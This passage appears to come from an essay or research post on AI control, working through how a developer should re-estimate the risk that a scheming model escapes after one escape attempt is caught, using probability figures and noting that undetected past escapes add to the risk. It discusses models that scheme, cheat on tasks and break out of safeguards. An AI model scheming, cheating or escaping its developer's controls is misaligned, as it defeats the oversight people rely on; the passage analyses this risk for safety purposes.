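The initial chance of scheming determines whether the risk appears to rise or fall, but it doesn't affect the risk after the catch. A developer that thought its model was probably safe will see the risk rise, while a more suspicious one will see it fall, even if both now face the same risk. The developer should therefore base its decision on the new risk, not on whether it rose or fell.

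The new risk depends on two improvements. Greater confidence in the existing safeguards lowers the chance of escape before the next catch from 5% to 2%, a factor of 2.5, and stronger safeguards then lower it to 1%, a factor of 2. If the chance of ever escaping fell in proportion, the overall risk would rise to 4% with only the greater confidence, or to 5% with only the stronger safeguards.

The gain in confidence is the more doubtful of the two. Suppose the developer initially thinks its safeguards are equally likely to be good or poor, and that a schemer has a 2% chance of escaping before it is caught if they are good and an 8% chance if they are poor. The average is 5%. A catch is almost as likely with poor safeguards (92%) as with good ones (98%), so seeing one lowers the average only to about 4.9%. To lower it to 2.5%, the developer would need further evidence that is about ten times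 as likely with good safeguards as with poor ones. A replay in which several independent safeguards stop the attempt might be that strong, but the caught attempt is probably easier to stop than those the developer missed.

The example also treats the catch as proof of scheming. If the developer thought there was a 40% chance that the model was only trying to cheat on its task, the same calculation would give a risk of 1.2% instead of 2%. The lower figure would be misleading, because Redwood Research leaves out escapes by models that are misaligned in other ways, and the Hugging Face attack shows that a model trying to cheat can also break out.

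Finally, the 2% covers only future escapes. If a successful escape could go unnoticed, the catch doesn't rule out that an earlier attempt had already succeeded. Taking Redwood Research's initial 5% as the chance of this, the total chance that the model has escaped or will escape is

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 7%.

This is more than three times the 2% in the example, and better safeguards can't reduce the part that comes from past attempts. Network records could reduce that part if they showed that no file as large as the weights had ever left the company's servers.
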